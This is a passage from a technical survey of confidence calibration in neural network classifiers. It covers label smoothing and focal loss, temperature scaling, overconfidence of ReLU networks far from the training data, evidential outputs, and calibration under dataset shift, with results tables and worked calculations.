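| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 2.72% | 3.00% | 0.95% | 2.54% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 2.27% | 2.34% | 1.35% | 1.37% | 2.14% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20.82% | 5.85% | 3.82% | 3.11% | 5.22% | 3.77% |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before temperature scaling and the lowest of these three losses afterward, though its advantage over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 is negligible. It also had the lowest ECE on all four datasets after histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the held-out accuracy of its bin.

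Wang and colleagues chose each loss's strength by its uncorrected ECE on the test data. This favors the softened losses before scaling but may hurt them after it, because the best strength for an uncorrected network may not be the best for a corrected one. For focal loss on newsgroup posts, they chose γ = 5, which lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 59.2%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that softening the labels mainly lowers average confidence to match average accuracy, without distinguishing between images. The best label smoothing strength, ε, was larger where the network was less accurate. It was 0.01 on house numbers, where accuracy was 95%, 0.05 on CIFAR-10, and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 65%. With more CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy rose and the best ε fell.

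### Easy and hard examples

They argue that the results after correction are poor because softening erases information about which examples are hard. Networks usually learn easy images first. Under cross-entropy, the logits of those images keep growing while the network is still learning the hard ones, so the final logits reflect the difference in difficulty. Label smoothing sets the same target for every image, so the logits of easy images stop growing once they reach it, and those of hard images later reach the same level.

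Suppose a two-class network trained with cross-entropy gives an easy image a logit gap of 8 and a hard one a gap of 3. Dividing both gaps by a temperature of 2.5 gives probabilities of 0.96 and 0.77. If label smoothing has brought both gaps to 2.9, the two images get the same probability at every temperature.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues recorded the epoch from which the network classified each training image correctly until the end of training. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and still separated images learned early from those learned late. With label smoothing, the logits formed a narrow peak in which the two groups overlapped. Focal loss compressed the logits less than label smoothing did.

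The experiment supports the claim that smoothing loses information, but losing information doesn't by itself raise ECE, which can be zero even when every image gets the same confidence. The remaining error must come from a distortion that a single temperature can't remove. Wang and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10 show such a distortion, with the smoothed network still overconfident on its least confident predictions after scaling. Histogram binning, which corrects each range of confidence separately, reduced that network's ECE to 0.94%, compared with 0.74% for cross-entropy.

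Müller and colleagues had already found that smoothing loses information. They used distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with ordinary labels had an error rate of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. Smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the conclusion, arguing that a smoothed network still preserves the relations between classes. But its evidence is probabilities averaged over all the images in a class, which don't show whether the differences between individual images survive.

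### A loss that sharpens predictions

If softening loses useful information, sharpening might preserve more of it. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss,

−(1 + p)^γ × ln p

which gives more weight to images the network already classifies confidently. On the 70/30 image, a direct calculation with γ = 1 puts its best report at about 0.82, so it is overconfident by 12 points even with unlimited data.

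As expected, inverse focal loss increased ECE before correction in most cases. After temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Plain cross-entropy already did well on house numbers, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best on newsgroup posts. With histogram binning, inverse focal loss did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. These results show that a loss can make overconfidence worse and still leave a network that is easier to correct, but they don't identify a loss that is best in general.

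### Replies to the objection

Komisarenko and Kull's later experiments favor focal loss even after temperature scaling. They trained a ResNet-50 five times with each loss and measured these ECEs after scaling:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal, γ = 1 | Focal, γ = 3 | Focal, γ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.03% | 1.05% | 1.48% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.01% | 1.66% | 1.28% | 1.83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.57% | 3.27% | 2.21% | 1.01% |

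On CIFAR-10, the improvement at γ = 7 came with a drop of almost two points in accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, focal loss was also slightly more accurate than cross-entropy.

Much of the conflict with Wang and colleagues comes from differing results for the cross-entropy networks. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of these networks after scaling was 1.35% in the 2021 experiments, 3.01% here and between 2.9% and 4.4% in the experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues. The networks and training recipes differed, but depth alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues report similar results with a 110-layer network. Their objection is well supported for label smoothing, which did worse than cross-entropy after scaling in both sets of experiments that tested it. The evidence for focal loss is mixed, but mostly favorable on the harder image datasets.

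Komisarenko and Kull also used the sharpening map as a correction. Their method, focal temperature scaling, fits a temperature and the map's γ on held-out data. It lowered the cross-entropy network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 3.01% to 2.13%, but focal loss with ordinary temperature scaling reached 1.28%.

Another approach is to train on calibration error directly. ECE is unsuitable as a loss because a small change in a prediction usually leaves it in the same bin, so training gets no useful gradient. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues split each prediction across several bins, with most weight on the nearest, and added the resulting error to the main loss. A second version of this term rewards low entropy on correct predictions and high entropy on wrong ones. Their best result on CIFAR-100 reduced ECE by 82% compared with cross-entropy and by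 70% compared with cross-entropy after rescaling, with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy.

Once a network has memorized its training set, a calibration term added to the loss has little left to correct, but Karandikar and colleagues report that the term still helps under a modified procedure they call interleaved training. Huang and colleagues object that soft bins have no clear theoretical guarantee and that the results can depend heavily on how the bins overlap.

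### Rejecting uncertain predictions

A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a doctor relies on the ranking of confidences, so losing the difference in confidence between easy and hard images could directly harm its ability to choose which scans to send. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested this on ImageNet and on street scenes where the network labels every pixel. They changed only the smoothing strength between training runs.

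Label smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate when every prediction was accepted. When the network could reject its least confident predictions, smoothing made the remaining ones less accurate, and stronger smoothing reduced accuracy further. When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1% of the accepted ImageNet predictions to be wrong, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly all of their predictions. In one street scene, the networks trained with and without smoothing both misclassified part of a sidewalk as road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident in the error.

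Smoothing need not change the ranking in a network that fits its data perfectly. With ε = 0.1, an image that is always A would get 0.95 and the 70/30 image 0.68, which is the right order. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to imperfectly fitted images. Compared with cross-entropy, smoothing adds an average downward push on the predicted class's logit equal to

ε × (1 − 1/K − probability that the prediction is wrong)

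With two classes and ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 for a prediction that is always right, 0.02 for one that is right 70% of the time, and −0.05 for one that is always wrong. The negative value means that smoothing raises the logit of the wrong prediction. Smoothing therefore lowers the logit most for predictions that are most often right.

Normalizing each image's logits by their overall size after training recovered most of the performance that label smoothing had cost networks in rejecting uncertain predictions. The normalization lowers confidence more where the largest logit is high. Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training recipes that papers often don't mention it, so an engineer who downloads a network to reject uncertain predictions should check how it was trained.

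### Softening some examples more than others

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes smoothing as a way to make a model less confident on all examples. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, see this as a fault shared by label smoothing, focal loss and entropy penalties. The network stays overconfident on hard examples if the penalty is weak, and becomes underconfident on easy ones if it is strong. They propose penalizing only the examples that the network seems unable to learn.

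Label relaxation is a simpler change to smoothing. In the version that *probly* (2026) benchmarks, the loss is zero whenever the true class has a probability of at least 0.9. Smoothing pulls an easy image back from 0.99 to a fixed target, but label relaxation doesn't, so it could preserve more of the difference between easy and hard images.

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, point out that uniform smoothing corrects only overconfidence. Their method uses the size of the network's internal features to estimate whether each prediction is overconfident or underconfident, and adjusts the smoothing to correct for either. They report lower ECE than recent alternatives on several image datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

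In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) combine focal loss with an extra "unknown" class. The loss penalizes the network when a wrong class gets more probability than "unknown", so confidence on a hard image can fall without shifting to a wrong class. In their experiments, "unknown" received more probability when the network was mistaken. They also argue for improving calibration during training even where temperature scaling works well, because engineers often train an existing network further on a new task, and a temperature fitted to the old outputs doesn't change the weights they start from.

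## Inputs far from the training data

A loss function scores a network only on its training examples. On an input that looks nothing like them, such as the photograph of gravel in the X-ray example, the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates from what it learned. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of classifiers extrapolates badly, with confidence approaching 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

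### Why confidence approaches 1

The theorem covers networks built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers can be fully connected, convolutional or residual, and pooling is allowed. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants.

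Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. The points tx form a ray, and the proof follows the network along it:

- Each region is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
- In that last region, the logit of class k is rₖt + aₖ, where the rate rₖ depends on the direction of the ray and aₖ is a constant. The gap between two logits therefore grows in proportion to distance, apart from a constant.
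- If class 1 has the highest rate, its softmax probability is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(r₁ − rₖ)t + aₖ − a₁)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every exponential shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical weights, because the scores of two such classes could grow at the same highest rate along a ray, and neither class's probability would then approach 1. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption, unless its output is constant. Two classes with different weights can still tie along particular rays, but the probability of choosing one of those rays at random is zero.

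The proof doesn't establish how far an input must go. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) suggests that the distance can be short, since the outputs of trained ReLU networks quickly became linear outside the range of the training data. The theorem doesn't cover smooth alternatives to ReLU, but they don't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues measured a network that used GELU, a common smooth alternative. It diverged from its target on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

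### Why rescaling or a different loss doesn't help

Suppose the logits of two classes grow with distance at rates of 3 and 1, with both constants zero. At a distance of 10 the logits are 30 and 10, and softmax gives the first class a probability within about two billionths of 1. A temperature of 2.5 cuts the gap between the logits from 20 to 8 and the probability to 0.9997. But at a distance of 25, the rescaled gap is 20 again. With a fixed temperature T, the classifier still reaches the same confidence, at T times the distance.

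Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because predictions on these inputs have the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That seems too strong if the output includes the raw logits, because a rule that flags logit gaps far larger than any in the training data would eventually catch these inputs.

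The proof doesn't depend on the loss and holds for any finite weights that meet the condition. A different loss can change the growth rates, and may lower them if it keeps the weights small. But label smoothing, for example, penalizes an excessive logit gap only on training images, and there are none far out along the ray. Squared error on raw outputs avoids softmax, but a network trained this way on targets of 1 and 0 can still output values such as 30 and 10, which are useless as probabilities.

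Changing the architecture helps. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that are centered on the training examples and fall to zero with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that far from all the examples, the logits become nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. This network also uses softmax and cross-entropy, so those two alone can't explain overconfidence far from the data.

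Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, attribute the overconfidence to using a single set of weights. A Bayesian network averages its predictions over many plausible sets. Suppose the logit gap grows at a rate that varies between these sets, following a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Far from the training data, every set gives one class a probability near 1, but only 98% of the sets favor the first class, so the average confidence levels off at 0.98. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, acknowledges the limitation that confidence converges to a constant below 1 that need not be close to an even split.

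### Softmax and evidential outputs along the same ray

An evidential network is supposed to have high vacuity, its measure of missing evidence, on unfamiliar inputs. The evidential network in the table has the same two logits, uses softplus as its output function, and adds 1 to the evidence for each class. The figures in this table and the next are direct calculations, not published results.

| Distance | Softmax probability of the first class | Dirichlet parameters | Dirichlet mean for the first class | Vacuity |
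|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 4.0 and 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 31 and 11 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 to 86 decimal places | 301 and 101 | 0.75 | 0.005 |

Softplus barely changes a large positive number, so the evidence grows in proportion to distance. The mean approaches 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 and never becomes one-hot. The vacuity, however, falls toward zero, which is meant to indicate that the training data included many similar examples, even though the input is moving further from that data.

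The mean also becomes one-hot if the evidence is the exponential of each logit, as in the evidential network in *probly*. At a distance of 10, that network's mean for the first class would be as close to 1 as the softmax probability, and its vacuity would be about 2 × 10⁻¹³. On this ray, the behavior of the mean therefore depends on the output function, but vacuity approaches zero with either one.

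The signs of the rates matter too. Here are the softplus results at a distance of 10 for three pairs of rates:

| Rates | Softmax probability of the first class | Dirichlet mean for the first class | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | almost 1 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 3 and −1 | almost 1 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| −1 and −3 | almost 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If only one rate is positive, the softplus mean approaches a one-hot distribution, though much more slowly than softmax. If both are negative, the evidence disappears and vacuity returns to 1, while softmax still gives one class almost all the probability because the logit gap is still 20.

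The evidential network is therefore cautious only along rays where every rate is negative. If each rate were independently as likely to be negative as positive, this would hold for one ray in four with two classes and about one in a thousand with ten. Trained networks need not follow those odds, but the loss does not determine the signs far from the data. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) attributes the original method's caution away from its training data to the Dirichlet prior and the KL penalty. Neither helps much on the first ray, because the prior adds only 1 to evidence of 30 and the penalty applies only to training images.

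A more reliable approach is to calculate the evidence from a probability density. In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) fit a density to the network's internal features of the training data and make the evidence for each input proportional to the density at its features. A density must integrate to 1, so raising it on the training data lowers it elsewhere. They prove that the evidence approaches zero as an input moves farther out along almost any ray, as long as the density has no extremely steep spikes and the features don't duplicate one another, so the prediction returns to a default chosen in advance. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also proves that, under certain conditions, its method's uncertainty reflects an input's distance from the training data.

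### Images can't be infinitely bright

The theorem requires input values that can grow without limit, but an image's pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images. Multiplying an image by 10, for example, pushes most of its pixels outside that range.

Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem persists under this limit. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the pixel values back to the valid range. On every dataset, the network was still over 95% confident about more than 98% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the color values to their maximum, which gives pale, speckled images that a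 camera is unlikely to produce.

More realistic unfamiliar inputs often make networks less confident. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved toward the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For cross-entropy, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If ten classes are equally common, every probability moves toward 10%.

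Kang and colleagues traced this drift to the internal features, which shrink in the later layers because they no longer match the patterns that the weights respond to. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants. The drift has exceptions, including images that an attacker has altered to mislead the network.

The two findings are compatible because Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis limits the length of the input, while Hein and colleagues let it grow indefinitely. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the features by 10. If an unfamiliar input's features are a tenth of the usual size, making the input ten times as large brings them up to the usual size.

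Within the realistic range, the choice of loss matters because it determines the constant answer. Kang and colleagues trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each possible decision: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant answer is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. The network abstained more often as they added noise to CIFAR-10 images. A standard cross-entropy classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

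### Training for low confidence on noise

To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalized confident predictions on them. They made half of these images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from random values, then blurred them and restored their contrast. Each batch contained as many noise images as real ones. In a stronger version of the method, they searched for the changes to each noise image, of at most 0.3 per pixel value, that gave the highest confidence, then penalized confidence on the altered image.

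These are average confidences for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Adversarially chosen noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

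With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. Plain noise training left high confidence on inputs very close to the noise images, and the adversarial version removed most of it. Neither version made much difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to the training images. Neither raised the error rate, which was between 8.4% and 8.9% for all three networks.

The theorem still applies to the adversarial version, because the network uses ReLU. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, and only 3.4% of the images had confidence above 95% after clipping. It was less effective on house numbers, where half the clipped images still exceeded 95% confidence. On CIFAR-100, the median factor stayed at 9.9, although none of the clipped images exceeded 95% confidence.

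### An extra class that takes over far away

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the output layer instead. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs, with the logit

w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

where the g's are the features entering the last layer and every weight w is positive. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to distance, while this one grows with its square. Rashid and colleagues prove that the extra class eventually wins along almost every ray in a ReLU network.

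The extra class may overtake the others only at a great distance. If its logit in the two-class example is 0.01t², it exceeds the first class's 3t only beyond a distance of 300, and at 100 the network is still practically certain of the first class. To make the extra class useful at shorter distances, Rashid and colleagues trained it on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

The table compares PreLoad with several alternatives by the share of unfamiliar inputs each method accepted when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Outlier Exposure uses the same extra images as PreLoad but trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. The "none" class is an extra class with an ordinary logit, and the density method fits a mixture of bell curves to the network's features. The far-away inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000.

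| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, realistic images and noise | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, realistic images and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| "None" class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Density of features | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

Outlier Exposure shows that training on unfamiliar images guarantees little about inputs far from the training data. The 20% for the "none" class is an average of five runs with an error of 20 points, which would result if four runs rejected every far-away input and the fifth accepted them all. The "none" class has an ordinary logit, which is the largest far from the data only if it happens to grow fastest with distance. On the more realistic inputs, the "none" class did about as well as PreLoad, so PreLoad's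 squared features probably contribute little there. Scaling inputs by 10,000 is also an easy test for PreLoad, because its extra logit grows with the square of distance.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) gets a similar guarantee by combining the classifier with a second network that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The combined model's confidence provably falls as the input moves away from the training data.

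### Networks that normalize their features

Layer normalization rescales the features of each input to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, because everything computed afterward stays bounded. Batch normalization doesn't give this protection because at test time it rescales features by averages from the training data, so an extreme input keeps its extreme features.

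Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. They proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every input. For networks without it, they constructed training sets that make the output grow without limit. When they fitted small networks to simple curves, the predictions of those without normalization continued in a straight line beyond the data, while the predictions of the others soon leveled off.

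The guarantee from Ziomek and colleagues depends on how training selects the weights. They show that some weights fit the training data perfectly but give arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalization, so no single bound covers every network that fits the data.

A bounded logit gap can also be large enough to make a classifier nearly certain. If layer normalization comes just before the last layer and gives 512 features an average square of 1, the feature vector has a length of about 23. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logit gap can then reach about 23, ignoring bias terms. At that gap, softmax gives the leading class a probability within about a ten-billionth of 1.

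## Inputs that have shifted from the training data

An X-ray from a new scanner still has a correct label, unlike an unrelated image such as a photograph of gravel. If the network is less accurate on the new scans, its average confidence must fall by the same amount for it to stay calibrated. Training doesn't ensure this, because the loss is computed only on the familiar scans.

### How calibration worsens with distortion

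In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, then tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased.

The table summarizes expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 distorted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile. Dropout here means averaging predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and the ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starts.

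| Dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped, but it left large calibration errors on the most distorted images. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on undistorted images, so it corrected only for the overconfidence seen on those images. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Extra capacity doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage, because a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original.

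### Why one correction can't suit both kinds of input

Suppose a two-class network reports 95% confidence on every familiar image and is right on 90% of them. On every shifted image, it reports 90% confidence but is right on only 70% of them. An engineer then subtracts the same amount from every confidence score.

| Reduction | Familiar confidence | Familiar ECE | Shifted confidence | Shifted ECE |
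|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5 points | 90% | 20 points |
| 5 points | 90% | 0 | 85% | 15 points |
| 10 points | 85% | 5 points | 80% | 10 points |
| 20 points | 75% | 15 points | 70% | 0 |

Lowering confidence by up to 5 points improves calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Each further point, up to 20, lowers the ECE on shifted images by one point but raises it by one point on familiar images, where accuracy hasn't dropped. The average of the two ECEs therefore stays at 7.5 points over that range.

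The Brier score favors a compromise because its penalty for a calibration gap is twice the square of the gap. With equal numbers of each kind of image, lowering confidence by 5 points gives an average penalty of 0.0225. Lowering it by 12.5 points leaves a gap of 7.5 points on both kinds and halves the average penalty to about 0.011.

A correction that treats all images alike can't remove both errors, because the network's confidence is too high by 5 points on familiar images and by 20 on shifted ones.

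### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that a classifier meets in use. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested eight tasks with more realistic shifts:

| Task | Classes | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |
| Broader categories (Entity30) | 30 | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |
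| Wildlife cameras | 182 | One set of locations | New locations |
| Breast density | 4 | One model of scanner | Other scanners and image types |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | One public collection | Another collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | One public collection | Collections with other equipment and locations |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Paintings, sketches, clip art and others |

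One study compared five training losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with an entropy penalty. For each loss and task, it included six network designs trained from scratch and four or five fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. It then compared ten ways of correcting the predicted probabilities after training.

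They trained 420 networks in total, one for each combination of task, loss and starting network, which suggests that they didn't repeat any combination with a different random start. Small differences on a single task are therefore weak evidence, but patterns across most of the tasks are more convincing.

### The best loss without correction

Label smoothing combined with an entropy penalty gave the best raw probabilities on shifted images. Among networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Accuracy was similar for all five losses.

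The formulas may explain why the combination helps. The table gives the probability that minimizes each loss at the strengths Roschewitz and colleagues used, ε = 0.05 for smoothing and β = 0.1 for the entropy penalty. These are direct calculations, not published results. The last column is for a memorized image in a task with 17 classes, like Living17.

| Loss | Many copies of the 70/30 image | One memorized image, 17 classes |
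|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.68 | 0.999 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The entropy penalty alone barely lowers the network's confidence on the memorized image. When smoothing has already moved that confidence away from 1, the penalty lowers it by another 4 points. With both, accuracy can therefore drop further before the network becomes overconfident.

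However, the amount of softening isn't adjusted to the particular shift. Roschewitz and colleagues used the same softening strengths on every task, chosen for the best average calibration on images like the training data, since an engineer wouldn't have the shifted images in advance. A new scanner that lowers accuracy by 2 points needs much less softening than one that lowers it by 20.

In the experiments with fine-tuned foundation models, the combined loss gave the best raw calibration under shift on six tasks, but on three of those six it worsened calibration on familiar images.

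### Whether the loss still matters after correction

After post-hoc correction, none of the softened losses consistently beat cross-entropy. For nearly every correction method, a statistical test found no significant difference between the losses. The test compared so many pairs that it could have missed modest differences, but the result gives an engineer little reason to change the loss if correction is possible.

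A correction fitted on familiar images can remove the benefit of softening. Suppose softening leaves a network 85% confident on familiar images that it classifies correctly 90% of the time. Temperature scaling then uses a temperature below 1 to raise this confidence to 90%, which also raises confidence on shifted images.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that correction helped current image networks on familiar images and under mild corruption, but under severe shift it raised the ECE of some of them. The harm was clearest for EVA, a large pretrained network.

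Temperature scaling could worsen calibration on shifted images if the network is underconfident on familiar ones. Suppose a two-class network has 80% confidence on familiar images and is right 90% of the time, while on shifted images it has 72% confidence and is right 70% of the time. A temperature of 0.63 raises its confidence on familiar images to 90%, matching its accuracy, but also raises its confidence on shifted images to 82%. The gap between confidence and accuracy on shifted images grows from 2 points to 12.

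### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Engineers can make the correction lower the network's confidence further by altering the held-out images used to fit it. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) did this in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* and obtained substantially better calibration under shift. This works best if the alterations resemble the changes in the images the network will later classify.

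Roschewitz and colleagues instead added photographs of textures unrelated to any of the eight tasks. They labeled each photograph with equal probability for every class, then fitted the correction on the mixed set. Among single networks, corrections fitted this way gave the best calibration under shift on every task, whatever the training loss.

The earlier network's confidence is 95% on familiar images and 90% on shifted ones. To calculate the effect on temperature scaling, suppose the engineer adds ten texture images, on which the network's confidence is also 95%, to a calibration set of 100 familiar images. The texture images count as half right, so the best confidence for the mixed set is (90 + 5)/110, or about 86%.

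| Calibration set | Temperature | Familiar confidence (90% right) | Shifted confidence (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Familiar images only | 1.34 | 90% | 84% |
| Familiar and texture images | 1.59 | 86% | 80% |

The texture images reduce the error under shift from 14 points to 10 but create an error of 4 points on familiar images. In the actual results, corrections fitted with texture images also had much lower ECE under shift but sometimes substantially higher ECE on familiar images.

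The textures helped on medical scans as well as on ordinary photographs, so they didn't need to resemble the task. This fits the idea that they work mainly by raising the temperature. A texture set about 10% as large as the familiar calibration set gave a good balance for most methods and tasks, though the best proportion varied.

More elaborate corrections adjust the predictions for each image separately. Energy-based calibration sets a temperature for each image from the overall size of its logits, and its standard version also uses unrelated images of textures. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when Roschewitz and colleagues gave it the same textures. Density-aware calibration softens predictions according to how far an image's features lie from familiar ones. It helped considerably on breast density, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on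 several other tasks.

### Why ensembles are different

An ensemble that averages its members' predictions can lower confidence where they disagree. Suppose three calibrated networks each give class A a probability of 0.90 on a familiar image, so their average is also 0.90. On a shifted image, two of them still give A 0.90 but the third gives it 0.10, so the average falls to 0.63. If the networks disagree more often on shifted images, averaging lowers confidence more on those images, where it needs to be lower.

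Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction was used. Correcting each network before averaging always gave a lower ECE under shift than correcting the average, but correcting the average was better for familiar images on five of the eight tasks.

This is probably because ensemble members sometimes disagree on familiar images too, which makes their average prediction underconfident there. Fitting a temperature to the average would then sharpen its predictions and reverse some of the drop in confidence on shifted images.

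Texture images often worsened the calibration of ensembles, especially on familiar images. Averaging has already softened an ensemble's predictions, so the higher temperature may soften them too much. When Roschewitz and colleagues applied no correction, ensembles trained with the combined loss were better calibrated under shift on every task than those trained with cross-entropy, but had a higher ECE on familiar images in five tasks.

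### Fine-tuned foundation models

Roschewitz and colleagues found that starting from a foundation model improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whichever loss they used for fine-tuning. Correcting several fine-tuned models separately and averaging them gave the best results overall. For single fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with texture images gave the best balance between calibration on familiar images and on shifted ones in six of the eight tasks.

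The larger size of foundation models doesn't explain their advantage, since among the networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. When Roschewitz and colleagues compared two versions of the same Vision Transformer, the pretrained one was better calibrated than the one trained from scratch.

Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that calibration under shift improved with model size. Many of the networks in their survey were pretrained on large datasets, so size may help mainly when there is enough pretraining data.

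It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the shifted images are to a foundation model. A model pretrained on images from the web has probably seen sketches and paintings, even if its fine-tuning data contain only photographs, so pretraining may improve calibration partly by making the shift smaller.

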